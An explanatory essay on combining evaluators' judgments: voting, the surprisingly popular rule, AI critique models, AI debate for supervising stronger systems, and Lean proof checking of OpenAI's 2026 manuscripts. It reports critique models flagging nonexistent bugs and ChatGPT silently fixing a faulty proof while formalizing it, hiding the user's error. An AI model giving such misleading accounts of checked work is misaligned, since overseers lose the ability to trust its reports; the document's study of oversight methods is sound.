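Voting combines people's verdicts without changing their skill or confidence. It helps if each evaluator is more likely to be right than wrong. When a problem has a tempting wrong answer, the majority can outvote the people who got it right.

Suppose five evaluators judge such a problem independently, and each has a 30% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

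- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² ≈ 13.2%, because there are ten ways to choose the three.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 ≈ 2.8%.
- All five are right with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%.

With five evaluators, the majority is right about 16% of the time, which is less often than a single evaluator. With 25 evaluators, this falls to about 2%. If each evaluator had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right 84% of the time with five evaluators and 98% with 25.

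Agreement can then give an outsider false confidence. If everyone who misses the problem gives the same tempting answer, at least four of the five evaluators will agree on the wrong answer 53% of the time and on the right answer only 3% of the time. So when at least four agree in this example, they are wrong about 94% of the time.

Weighting votes by confidence doesn't necessarily produce the right answer. When Trouche and colleagues gave people the logic problem about Paul, Linda and Patrick, confidence averaged 85% for right answers and 75% for the usual wrong ones. If 30% of voters are right and votes count in proportion to confidence, the right answer gets 0.3 × 85 = 25.5 points and the wrong one gets 0.7 × 75 = 52.5. A discussion can do better than a vote because one person who has the right answer can explain it to the others.

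### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed another way to count votes. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than the group predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

In a hypothetical group, 30% of people have the right answer to a tricky problem. They know it is tricky, so they expect 50% of the group to agree with them. The other 70% find the wrong answer obvious and expect 10% of the group to give the right one.

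| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the 30% who are right | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted by the 70% who are wrong | 10% | 90% |
| Average prediction | 22% | 78% |
| Actual share | 30% | 70% |

The average prediction for the right answer is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22%. Its actual share is higher, at 30%, so it is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. A majority vote would have selected the wrong answer.

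The rule works here because the people who are right know that many others will be wrong. If they had assumed that 90% of the group agreed with them, the average prediction would have been 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10 = 34%. The right answer would then have been less popular than predicted, and the rule would have rejected it. For the rule to work in this example, the people who are right must expect less than about 77% agreement.

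Mata and colleagues' findings suggest that the rule could work on the CRT. About 39% of their Indiana students solved the average problem, and those who solved all three expected a little over half of the others to solve each one. If every solver had expected 55% of the others to solve the problem, the rule would select the right answer as long as the students who missed it expected fewer than about 29% to solve it. Those students nearly always thought that most others had given the same tempting answer they had, but the researchers did not ask for the percentages the rule needs.

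The rule can also reject a right answer that most people have found. Suppose 80% of a group solve a problem without noticing that it contains a trap, and expect only 2% to get it wrong. The other 20% fall into the trap and expect 30% to give the same answer as them. The average prediction for the wrong answer is then 7.6%, well below its actual share of 20%, so the rule selects it.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions about US state capitals and general knowledge, and on judgements about skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Most of these tasks depend on knowledge rather than logic, and someone who knows an obscure fact may not expect the same of other people as someone who has spotted the trick in a puzzle.

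### Critiques written by AI systems

An evaluator who can't find a mistake may still recognize it when somebody points it out. Some researchers therefore train AI systems to write critiques of answers. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for flaws in summaries of texts, and those who could read a model's critiques found about 50% more.

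A critique improves skill only if the evaluator can check it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that models caught more errors in computer code than paid human reviewers did. But the models also reported errors that did not exist, which could lead a trusting evaluator to reject good code. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many errors as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

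### Debate between two AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so the judge would only have to follow the refutation.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Later experiments had better results when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% of the time after hearing one expert argue for one answer. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, people who read debates between language models got 88% of the questions right, compared with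 60% without help. Some of this benefit probably came from facts in the hidden text. When Kenton and colleagues tested debates without a hidden text in 2024, AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered directly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people without giving the debaters a hidden text. They recruited 507 non-experts online and divided them among five experiments. Each participant chose which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded exploratory research.

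In the debate condition, participants then read three rounds of argument between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, each defending a different statement in at most 100 words per round. They chose again and rated their confidence. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for one of the statements, which could be true or false, and participants could question it.

| Method | Right before | Right after |
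|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant. But people in the debate condition started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing again would have raised their average to about that level. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 is not clearly better than guessing. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

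Another group provides some further support for debate. These participants went from 52% to 63% after reading a debate, although the change was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Discussing the question with each other afterwards made no difference (62%). Groups that discuss logic problems usually do better than this, probably because their members can work out who is right through discussion, which they can't do for a question about the history of supersonic flight.

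Voting added less than the table suggests. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from the answers of people in the other conditions. Individually, those people were already right about 61% of the time after the debate, so most of the improvement came from reading the debates.

People's confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. They were still overconfident if their ratings are read as probabilities. Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate.

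When weaker AI models replaced the human judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%.

These were disputes about facts, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty did not come from reasoning through several steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether debate would help people notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and experts did not verify them.

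### What a proof assistant checks

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check the individual steps of a proof in place of a person. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and results already proved. The author's reputation and the believability of the conclusion make no difference. An accepted proof establishes the formal theorem, provided the program works correctly and the proof uses no extra assumptions.

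A person still has to judge whether the formal theorem expresses what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a company's income minus its costs is never negative. If she writes both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will accept a correct proof even if the company loses money, because its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero (3 − 5 is 0).

Epoch AI makes the same point about 68 problems it prepared for testing AI systems. A solution that passes Lean's checks is trustworthy if the problem statement is formalized correctly. Epoch AI had an AI system translate 18 of the statements into Lean, and warned that errors might remain because its staff are not Lean experts.

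Even a correct formal theorem does not show that the accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof, which said that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². That can't be right, because at x = 0 this product is −1 and p(x) is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who took this as approval of her own proof would be wrong.

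Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It published a written proof and a Lean version. One bound claimed in the written proof requires information about four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five and so proves less.

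The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Because of the mismatch, readers can't rely on the Lean check when they use an intermediate result from the paper.

An AI critique helped here. When the researchers told ChatGPT they suspected a mistranslation and asked it to find one, it found the difference between four and five derivatives in less than four minutes. They could then confirm the difference by comparing the two texts.

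### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, on 372 problems. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, so the rest depend on human readers to check them.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the problem, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the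 issues in an internal audit.

Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign if the translation into Lean kept the mistake. But if the translator silently corrected it, as ChatGPT did with the faulty factors, the error would stay in the manuscript.

Human readers may also be unable to follow the reasoning they are judging. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. The mathematician also asked ChatGPT about the results, and it called at least one of the high-profile ones a serious hallucination. A reader who can't follow a paper can't tell whether the paper or such a critique is mistaken.

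Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and readers could use a full record of its attempts to estimate how often it produces a convincing but wrong proof, and so decide how far to trust a proof that nobody has checked.
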